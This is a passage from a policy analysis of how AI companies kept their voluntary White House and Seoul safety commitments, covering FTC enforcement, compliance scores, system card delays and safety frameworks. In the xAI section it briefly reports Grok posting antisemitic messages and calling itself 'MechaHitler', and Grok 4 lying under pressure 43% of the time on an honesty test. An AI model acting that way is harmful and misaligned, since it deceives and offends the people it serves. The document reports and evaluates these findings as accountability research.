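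A company might also raise a free speech defense. In objecting to the FTC's plan to police distorted AI answers, TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the agency's power over deception rests on its authority over commercial speech, meaning speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A company could try the same argument for a policy pledge made beside the president, but it would be less convincing once the company had used the pledge to advertise its products.

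Even if it wins a case, the FTC can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. It can seek an order to stop the practice, and it often reaches long-term settlements that allow monitoring and fines for later violations. Years of monitoring might be worse for a large AI company than a single fine, but that outcome is unlikely.

Nonnecke (2023) argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that the commitments would also be useful because testing and reporting would generate documents that the FTC could use as evidence. She also thought that voluntary reporting might achieve what a law could not, because a federal court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements. However, the FTC can test a specific claim in a system card and has much less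 to work with when a company publishes nothing, so fear of the FTC could make reports more accurate but also shorter.

Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the pledges, but the agency does not appear to have brought a case over them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration (Reed Smith, *America's AI Action Plan*). The FTC still kept its authority over deceptive practices, and in the summer of 2026 it opened a probe that covers Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed both companies for marketing materials and documents on safety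 incidents and safeguards (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

States can bring similar cases, since their consumer protection laws give them nearly the same powers. Eight of them sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT puts children at risk (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). The reported complaints concern harm to users and what companies tell their customers, and press accounts do not mention the 2023 promise to publish reports. An FTC case is therefore legally possible, but it would work best against a company that advertised the pledge and then published nothing about a new model that clearly led the industry. It would be little help when a report is late or thin.

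### How long the promise lasts

The commitments have no end date, but the companies "intend" them "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In July 2023 the administration expected to write such rules. Zients said it would press Congress for the authority "to hardwire these actions so they're enduring", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), and the September fact sheet called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, presented them as a contribution to the discussion of new laws for highly capable AI.

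The clause depends on new regulation and not on who is president, so the commitments outlived both the administration that arranged them and President Biden's executive order, which had built on them. But the change of government removed the people most likely to remind companies of what they had signed. The clause also records only an intention, and nothing in the commitments stops a company from withdrawing.

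The clause doesn't make clear which regulations would end the promise. It doesn't specify federal law, so a state or foreign law might qualify. The eight commitments range from watermarking to cancer research, and a law on public reports would cover only one or two of them. Such a law could be read as replacing only the sixth commitment, or as covering too little to end any of the eight. If a law applied only to the largest developers, it would be unclear whether the smaller signatories were still bound. Nobody is responsible for declaring the commitments expired, so each company can decide for itself whether a new reporting law has replaced its promise.

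## What the White House signatories published by the end of 2024

No government office was responsible for checking whether companies kept the White House pledge. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues released scores for how well all 16 signatories had kept it, based on what each company had made public by 31 December 2024. Nearly a quarter of the scoring questions concern public reporting, so the study is the best single record of what the signatories published in the first 17 months.

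### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, from the White House text. Seven of the questions are about whether a company publicly reports its model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, effects on societal risks, and adversarial testing results.

The researchers picked one flagship model or product for each company, such as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Amazon's Nova. They looked for evidence in the company's own blog posts, technical reports, model cards and usage policies, with some help from Perplexity, an AI search tool. They ignored press coverage, leaks and outside analysis. A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, that it acted without telling anyone, or that the researchers missed the right page. This ambiguity is a serious problem for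 most of the commitments, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence of keeping them. It matters less for public reporting, because a report that nobody can find hardly fulfils the promise.

The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the items, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. But about 53% of the final scores were a yes, and two scorers guessing at that rate would agree about half the time by chance (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, since (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51. A company's score on any single question therefore deserves some caution, though averages over many questions are more reliable.

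### Plenty of description, less testing

Across all 30 indicators, the companies averaged 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Public reporting averaged 64%, second only to watermarking among the eight commitments. Watermarking scored higher partly because half the companies make no audio or images and got those points automatically.

On public reporting alone, Anthropic scored 100%. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia scored 86%, and Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 71%. Salesforce and Stability AI scored 57%, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI scored 43%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 14%.

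The totals hide a sharp divide between the seven items. The table counts the companies that earned each point.

| Item reported | July 2023 signers (7) | September 2023 signers (8) | Apple | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 8 | Yes | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 7 | 8 | No | 15 |
| Limitations | 6 | 6 | No | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 5 | 7 | No | 12 |
| Societal risks | 4 | 3 | No | 7 |
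| Safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 | 0 | No | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 3 | 2 | No | 5 |

The companies earned 55 of 64 points (86%) in the top four rows, which describe the product, but only 17 of 48 (35%) in the bottom three, which concern risk and testing.

Companies could earn many of the descriptive points with almost no extra effort. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI, for example, earned the point for describing inappropriate uses through their user guidelines, terms of service or acceptable use policies. Companies write such documents to protect themselves legally and would have them even without a White House pledge.

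The White House signatories agreed to report the results of their adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described how they had attacked their own models, but Wang and colleagues found that none had reported the results.

Five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues gave it only for tests of severe risks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or harm to children. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published other safety tests, such as measures of toxic output, but none that met this standard. If any published safety test had counted, ten companies would have earned the point.

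The companies could also argue that they had promised to report the safety evaluations they "conducted", so a company that never tested its model for weapons risks had no such results to publish. The first commitment, on red teaming, covered whether it should have run those tests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red teaming had covered every risk on the White House list. Google's published account left out tool use, for example, and Microsoft's testing toolkit left out a model's ability to copy itself.

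Self-replication was the most unusual item on that list and the hardest to cover. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that covered the whole list, had a head start on it because the Alignment Research Center had tested early models from both for self-replication before they signed. This is more consistent with the commitments codifying existing practice than with them changing what companies did.

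### Early signers and late signers

July signers scored higher overall than September signers (69.0% against 44.6%), and Frontier Model Forum members scored higher than the other ten companies (74.4% against 40.7%). Both gaps are smaller on the seven public reporting indicators, where July signers earned 76% of the available points and September signers 61%, while Forum members earned 81% and the others 54%.

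The July signers' higher overall score comes entirely from the three items on risk and testing, where they earned 12 of 21 points (57%) and the September signers earned 5 of 24 (21%). No September signer reported a severe-risk evaluation. On the four descriptive items, the September signers did slightly better, with 29 of 32 points (91%) against 25 of 28 (89%).

This probably has more to do with the companies' businesses than with how seriously they took the pledge. Most of the September signers were not building models near the industry frontier, so they had less reason to ask whether their models could help someone make a weapon. Palantir and Scale AI did not have a flagship model to score, so Wang and colleagues used the companies' software platforms instead.

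A better test of the pledge is whether any company started doing something new. Before the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already published safety results for their latest flagship models. At the end of 2024, only the same four and Amazon were reporting severe-risk evaluations. The four had also widened the range of dangerous capabilities they reported on. Google's PaLM 2 report covered toxic and biased output, for example, while its Gemini report also covered potential misuse. But the models had become more capable, which would have given the companies a reason to test for more even without the pledge.

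### Amazon and Inflection

Amazon and Inflection, where a commitment effect should be easiest to see, went in opposite directions.

Amazon apparently reported no safety tests on its first Titan language models. In 2024 it published a service card for a later Titan model, and in December it released a technical report and model card for its new Nova models. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon reported testing Nova for CBRN risks, hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. It also listed the models' limitations and warned that they were not designed to give legal, medical or financial advice. Of the seven public reporting points, Amazon missed only the one for adversarial results.

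Amazon's reporting on Nova is the clearest improvement by any of the original seven, but it is hard to attribute to the White House. Under the July wording, a company probably owed a report only for a model more powerful than any other in the industry, and Nova was not. The pledge may have helped, but Amazon had other reasons to publish. It had joined the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and it was selling Nova to businesses that compare suppliers' documentation.

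Inflection signed the same text on the same day. For Inflection 3.0, its flagship at the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found example answers showing the model's abilities, a section on known limitations, and terms of service listing forbidden uses. They found no safety evaluations, discussion of societal risks or adversarial testing results. Inflection had said in 2023 that outside experts were testing its models and that it was expanding its work on weapons risks. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. The remaining company turned to business customers under new managers, who seem to have felt little bound by the pledge.

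### Some odd scores

Some of the individual scores are hard to defend. OpenAI got 71% for public reporting, behind IBM and Nvidia, and one of its two lost points was for limitations. Wang and colleagues explain that the o1 system card describes several safety problems but does not give a comprehensive account of the model's limitations. However, their published criterion requires only that the limitations be specific to the company's model. Cohere earned the same point for stating which languages its model supports, and Google for a short section at the end of its Gemini report. By that standard OpenAI should have earned the point too, which would have put it level with Amazon and Google at 86%.

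The other point OpenAI lost, for appropriate uses, was a fairer deduction. Its usage policies list what people may not do with its models, but Wang and colleagues found no similar description of what the models are suited for.

The scores for societal risks are also inconsistent. Meta lost the point because its card for Llama 3.3 covered weapons, cybersecurity and child safety but not fairness or bias. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because the o1 card assessed weapons risks and the effects on different occupations. They also count CBRN tests among Anthropic's work on societal risks.

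The scores also depend on which model was chosen as each company's flagship. Wang and colleagues scored Google on Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, although Google announced Gemini 1.5 two months later. For Gemini's intended uses, they cite a document that their bibliography lists as the model card for Gemma, a separate family of smaller models that anyone can download. They scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model of its own, although its main AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's 71% is therefore of little use for judging Copilot, the assistant most of its customers use.

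Wang and colleagues report two figures inconsistently. The main text puts Palantir's overall score at 36.7%, while the table of results has 47%. The difference equals the three points they automatically awarded Palantir for protecting model weights because it does not seem to develop frontier models. In the shorter, peer-reviewed version, the overall average is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. Neither discrepancy affects the public reporting scores, and changing a point or two for OpenAI or Meta would not alter the broad pattern.

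### No baseline and no outsiders

The bigger limitation is that the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies outside the pledge, such as Mistral and xAI, which would have been the obvious comparison. It can therefore show how much the signatories disclosed, but not how much of that was because they had signed.

Wang and colleagues do not claim that the pledge caused what they found. They propose a progress report six months after signing, partly to learn what companies changed "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments". They also note that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

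The study is also a weaker test of the exact promise the companies made. They had committed to publish a report for every significant new release within scope, but Wang and colleagues looked at one flagship per company on one date. A company that documented its best-known model and skipped the others could still have scored 100%. The scoring also ignored timing, so a card published three months late counted as much as one published on launch day.

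### Releases and delays

Reports for the biggest launches usually came out on time. The table lists some of the main releases by Forum members between the signing and the end of 2024.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with vision, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | September 2023 | System card | None |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | October 2023 | System card | None |
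| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 (preview) | No card of its own | – |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | December 2023 | Technical report | None |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | Model card | None |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | Model card, with a full paper in July | None for the card |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | System card, 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Addendum to the Claude 3 card | None |
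| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | System card | None |
| Nova | Amazon | December 2024 | Technical report and model card | None |
| o1 and Sora | OpenAI | December 2024 | System cards | None |

Anthropic's addendum covered less than a new card would have. Wang and colleagues had to rely on the Claude 3 card for the model's limitations and intended uses, and took only the newer test results from the addendum. Documenting an upgrade this way is reasonable as long as the older card still describes the newer model accurately.

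The two exceptions in the table both belong to OpenAI, the company that had done most to establish system cards. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that could handle much longer texts, and OpenAI presented it as more capable. If so, it was arguably more powerful than any model on the market, and therefore covered by even the narrow July wording. OpenAI could reply that it was an update to a model that already had a card. The White House text sets no threshold for when an update counts as a new model, so the commitment was weakest for this kind of release.

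How late OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was depends on which release is counted. OpenAI released the model for text and images on 13 May 2024, and began giving a small group of ChatGPT users the new voice mode at the end of July. The system card, which is mostly about voice, appeared just over a week after that limited launch. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on the model in four phases from early March to late June, using the voice mode in the iPhone app in the last phase. OpenAI could fairly say that it documented the new and riskier feature at about the time people got it.

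That defence does not work for the text model. OpenAI says in the card that it ran a final round of dangerous-capability tests before the model launched, and those tests were mainly on text. So it probably had most of those results in May, when millions of people started using GPT-4o, but it did not publish them until August. The pledge had no deadline, so the delay did not breach it.

The GPT-4o system card reported more rigorous testing than the one for GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI had relied on contractors' judgement that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits. It gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, and the model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI also randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o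 that would not refuse. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium because of the model's ability to persuade people.

The companies had agreed to report on dangerous capabilities, so these results are the kind the White House wanted. But the tests and risk ratings came from the Preparedness Framework, a safety framework OpenAI had published in December 2023. OpenAI would probably have produced these results for its own decisions anyway, and the pledge at most gave it a reason to publish them.

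### What the companies credited to the pledge

The GPT-4o card contains the most direct link between a model report and the White House. In it, OpenAI says it is sharing the card "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House". OpenAI does not say that it wrote the card because of the commitments. It had already called system cards a key part of its approach in its June 2023 comment to the NTIA, before the commitments existed.

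OpenAI had earlier given the White House less credit for the format. In an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) traced its system cards to earlier research on model and system cards. It reported two new cards since the pledge, for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4's vision feature, and described DALL·E 3 as its first major public release of a new model since signing.

One detail in that update does look like an effect of the commitments. OpenAI says that it tested DALL·E 3 for help with making, acquiring or spreading CBRN weapons "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". Testers checked whether the model could produce useful diagrams and visual instructions. They found minimal risk because the images were inaccurate, the model refused some requests, and anyone trying to build a weapon would need much more than a picture. Few people would think of an image generator as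 a weapons risk, so OpenAI could plausibly have run the test because CBRN risks were on the government's list. However, it had tested GPT-4 on similar questions before the pledge and may have extended that testing to DALL·E 3 on its own initiative.

By February 2025 the link between system cards and the White House commitments had become closer. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the AI summit in Paris, describes the contents of a system card in almost the same words as the White House text, including "limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". The document is officially about the promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but it lists six cards released "since signing the voluntary commitments", starting with DALL·E 3, whose card came out before either summit. The phrase must therefore refer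 to the White House commitments.

The six cards are for DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision feature, GPT-4o, o1, Sora and Operator, a web-browsing agent whose card followed in January 2025. GPT-4 Turbo is not on the list, though OpenAI says that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". OpenAI also promises an account of limitations, the item on which Wang and colleagues marked the o1 card down.

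OpenAI's overall record improved somewhat after it signed in July 2023. In the 15 months before then, it had published two cards, but none for ChatGPT. In the 17 months to the end of 2024, it published six, counting o1-preview and o1 separately, but none for GPT-4 Turbo. It was also releasing more products, so the share of major releases with a card may have changed much less than the number of cards.

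The other July signers and Salesforce made similar claims. Wang and colleagues found that all seven July signers had published material connecting their conduct to the commitments, compared with only one of the nine companies that signed later. They praise Anthropic's page in particular because it lists each promise the company has made to governments, what it has done about each one, and where the promises overlap. Such a page makes a company easier to check, but it can also present existing practices as the result of a promise.

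Wang and colleagues thought some of the other claims were too generous. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they took to require more than public disclosure. Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, in 2024, covered the company as a whole, so it was not a model report. It described how Microsoft was building up its capacity for outside red teaming, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether outside experts had tested the company's own models.

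Companies have good reasons to credit a pledge even if it changed nothing, because doing so pleases the government that arranged it and supports the argument that voluntary promises make laws unnecessary. Their statements are better evidence that they used the White House text as a checklist for describing their reports than that they would have published nothing without it.

### The first anniversary

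MIT Technology Review took up the same question in July 2024, a year after the announcement. It contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that it found progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws, and public reporting. The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), describes the progress as welcome but "with big caveats", and adds that it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

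Other reviewers were harsher. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence patchy and said this raised questions about self-regulation. Hindi (2024) wrote in *Hickok* that Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer whom MIT Technology Review had quoted, thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and that the United States needed regulation.

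By the anniversary, people had been using GPT-4o for almost ten weeks without a system card. OpenAI published the card, with its sentence about the White House, 18 days later. The launch of voice mode is the more likely reason for the timing, but the anniversary had just reminded OpenAI's critics of what the company had promised.

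## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House had dealt mostly with American companies, but the Seoul list also included developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; Mistral AI, a French developer; the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics; the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi; xAI, Elon Musk's AI company; and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

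Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris (MLex, 2025). Nvidia had already signed the White House text, but the other three had not. These were Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The total rose to 20 companies, half of which had made no promise to the White House. Any effect of the Seoul text should be easiest to see in those ten.

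### The White House list without its details

In the opening paragraph of AGORA's copy of the text, the signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list the eight White House commitments in their original order. The sixth is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This repeats the heading of the White House commitment almost word for word but omits its closing phrase about societal risks such as bias.

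The two governments did not carry over any of the text under that heading. The Seoul version has no promise of a report for each new model and no list of what a report should contain, so a company could plausibly satisfy it with a product page and an acceptable use policy.

The Seoul definition of "frontier AI" is somewhat wider than the White House scope of July 2023. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only matches the leader counts. A model well behind the leader is still not covered, which probably excluded most of what Naver or Samsung was building.

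### The two transparency clauses

The eight numbered commitments come after this paragraph, and the last two concern openness.

Clause VII commits companies to "public transparency" on how they implement the first six clauses, which cover risk assessment, thresholds for intolerable risk, safeguards, what to do when a model crosses a threshold, further investment in these practices, and internal accountability. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still share what it withholds with "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate.

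The Seoul clause gives companies more room to protect trade secrets than the White House exception for dangerous capabilities does, but it is stricter about disclosing nothing at all. Under both, the company decides what to withhold.

It is open to argument how much clause VII requires companies to publish about a particular model. Clause I obliges companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened unless the company publishes something about that model. On this reading, clause VII comes close to requiring a system card. But the opening paragraph says that companies will demonstrate compliance by publishing a safety framework. A company could argue that a general description of its testing procedure is enough, and I think the wording slightly favours the company. Critics took the stricter view in 2025, when they accused Google of breaching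 the commitments.

Under Clause VIII, a company should explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society help assess the risks of its models, judge whether its safety framework is adequate, and check that it follows the framework. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The White House text did not include outside checks on whether a company follows its own policy.

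### Frameworks by the Paris summit

The only commitment with a deadline was the safety framework, which the signatories agreed to publish by the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. It was to be "focused on severe risks". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), presents the frameworks as the main result and does not mention reports on individual models.

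METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, keeps the best running count of frameworks. Three signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had detailed frameworks before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve, adding Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

Several of the frameworks came out just before the deadline. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* includes a copy of METR's list that dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February. Google published a second version of its framework the same month.

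After that the count stopped rising. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve companies, so eight of the 20 signatories were still missing. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no framework for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

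Zhipu's status is disputed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed it in November 2025 as having published a framework. In July 2026, however, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stated that the company had no published framework and urged it to write one. The later judgement agrees with METR's.

A published framework meets the commitment only if it contains the thresholds and stopping rules that the Seoul text asks for. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight. Cohere's had neither and also lacked capability thresholds. Naver's and Nvidia's had no capability thresholds either, though the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk directly.

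The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, graded the original 16 signatories soon after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. METR's list also shows six original signatories without a severe-risk framework, so the F grades may largely reflect missing documents, although the group's announcement does not name the six companies that failed. The grades are one campaign group's opinion, but other reviewers also gave low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company adopting the best practice of every peer would score 54%, triple the median, which puts the median at about 18%.

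The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly.

### Which signatories began reporting on models after Seoul

If the Seoul commitments also spread model reports, some signatories should have published their first one after joining. The table uses a loose standard that counts any published safety test, including one for toxic or biased output. The framework column follows METR's count.

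| Signatory | Signed White House text? | Framework by December 2025? | Earliest model report with safety tests | Before or after joining in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Nova report, December 2024 | After |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Claude 2 model card, July 2023 | Before |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | By December 2024; first date not checked | Not checked |
| G42 | No | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
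| Google | Yes | Yes | PaLM paper, 2022 | Before |
| IBM | Yes | No | By December 2024; first date not checked | Not checked |
| Inflection | Yes | No | None found by December 2024 | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | LLaMA paper, February 2023 | Before |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Paper on Bing, February 2023 (few results) | Before |
| Mistral | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| Naver | No | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
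| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | DALL·E 2 document, April 2022 | Before |
| Samsung | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | No | Yes | Grok 4 model card, August 2025 | After |
| Zhipu | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| Magic (joined 2025) | No | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
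| MiniMax (joined 2025) | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| Nvidia (joined 2025) | Yes | Yes | By December 2024; first date not checked | Before |

"Not checked" leaves open whether and when the company published such a report. Amazon's date is also uncertain, because the service card it published for a Titan model in 2024 might count under such a loose standard.

Six companies were reporting safety tests before they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have started the practice at those companies. Only Amazon and xAI have a first report dated after signing, and Amazon had already made a fuller promise in the White House commitments. Of the ten Seoul signatories that had not signed the White House commitments, only xAI has a record clear enough to trace step by step.

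### xAI's path to a model card

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, nine days before the White House event. The company joined neither the group that made commitments there nor the September group. When it introduced its first model, Grok-1, that November, it included a short model card with no safety results.

xAI then signed in Seoul. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, said in the British government's press release that the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". For the Paris deadline xAI produced a framework, though only in draft, as an earlier version of the list kept by METR records. It promised a final version within three months and missed that date.

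xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. There was little doubt that the model fell within the Seoul definition of frontier AI, at least by the company's own account. During the launch Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, the Grok chatbot had been posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler", which made the lack of any safety document more conspicuous. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted at the time that Grok 4 had no model card (Willison (2025) also complained about the earlier antisemitic posts).

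A week after Grok 4 launched, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had never joined the White House commitments but had signed the Seoul ones. She read the Seoul text as a promise to disclose capabilities, inappropriate uses and the outcomes of risk assessments. xAI did not answer when she asked whether a system card existed. Hendrycks denied that the company had skipped safety testing and said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and a break with other major developers' practice.

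If Hendrycks was right, xAI had done the assessment that clause I required but had not been open about it in the way clause VII was meant to ensure.

xAI published a card on 20 August 2025, 42 days after the launch and 15 months after it signed in Seoul. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is about seven pages long without its references and sorts the tests into three groups.

The first group covers the model's willingness to help with crime. xAI sent the model thousands of harmful requests in several languages, and the model answered at most 1% of them, even when the testers used jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with tools will carry out harmful tasks, the rate was 14%.

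The second group covers traits that might make a model hard to control, and its results were less favorable. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie, Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time, even when instructed to be honest. The company's decision to publish this figure suggests that it was not writing purely for publicity.

The third group covers dangerous knowledge. Grok 4 correctly answered 60% to 71% of questions on a virology test, depending on the version, while human experts score 22.1%. It also scored 44% to 47% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI responded with filters for biological and chemical weapons requests and rated the overall risk as low. The company did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, arguing that governments restrict the relevant information and materials. It cited outside tests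 showing that the model's hacking skills were below a professional's, but did not name the tester.

The card does not mention the Seoul commitments. xAI presents the tests as following its Risk Management Framework, and the final version of that framework has the same date as the card. The commitments may therefore have had an indirect effect, by giving xAI a reason to write a framework that then gave the company categories to report on.

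xAI's persuasion test, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, came from OpenAI, whose o1 system card xAI cited. Its test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, came from Anthropic. This borrowing from rivals is consistent with peer emulation, though companies also use common tests because they are available and allow comparison.

The card's timing fits other causes at least as well as the Seoul commitments. It appeared five weeks after Nolan's article and 18 days after European Union rules for general-purpose models took effect. Those rules covered new models released from 2 August, and the EU would not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Grok 4 was already on sale, so the law did not yet require the card. But xAI had signed only the safety chapter of the EU's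 code of practice, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The card also states that customers in the EU could use the versions xAI had tested.

The Seoul pledge was in force throughout, including when Grok 2 and Grok 3 were released, but it did not lead to a report. It did give critics a specific promise to quote in July 2025, which may have made their criticism harder to ignore. I think the criticism and the approaching law mattered more than the pledge itself.

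xAI continued to publish model cards, releasing its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, each on the day of the model's launch. By the end of December, the company was describing its framework as compliant with California's new transparency law (xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025)). The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, calls the document a model card. In the later card for Grok 4.5, xAI shifted the emphasis and said the document's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. Despite xAI's regular publication, the Future of Life Institute gave the company a D- for risk assessment in July 2026.

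### Did Seoul spread frameworks more than system cards?

The evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to write frameworks is fairly good. Three companies had frameworks before Seoul and twelve had them ten months later. Several were published in the week before the deadline, and none in the nine months after March 2025. Deadline pressure would produce that pattern, unlike a steady spread through imitation. G42 and Naver are the strongest cases. Neither was competing for the lead in frontier models or had promised anything to the White House, so it is hard to see why they would have written policies on catastrophic risk without the Seoul commitments.

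Developers also faced other pressures to adopt frameworks. From November 2024, the EU circulated drafts of its code of practice that would require the largest developers to have a framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already had frameworks to copy.

The Seoul commitments also seem to have had little effect in China. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had a framework on METR's list. Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed, according to the Future of Life Institute. The sample is very small, but a promise to two foreign governments may carry less weight with companies that answer mainly to a domestic regulator.

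For model reports, the dated cases suggest the opposite. Most of the companies whose records are clear were already reporting before they joined, Inflection's reporting declined, and xAI began only after 15 months and three major releases. This is roughly what one would expect from the Seoul text, which set a deadline for frameworks but not for model reports. A company also writes a framework only once and can do so without revealing test results, whereas model reporting requires publishing new results with every release.

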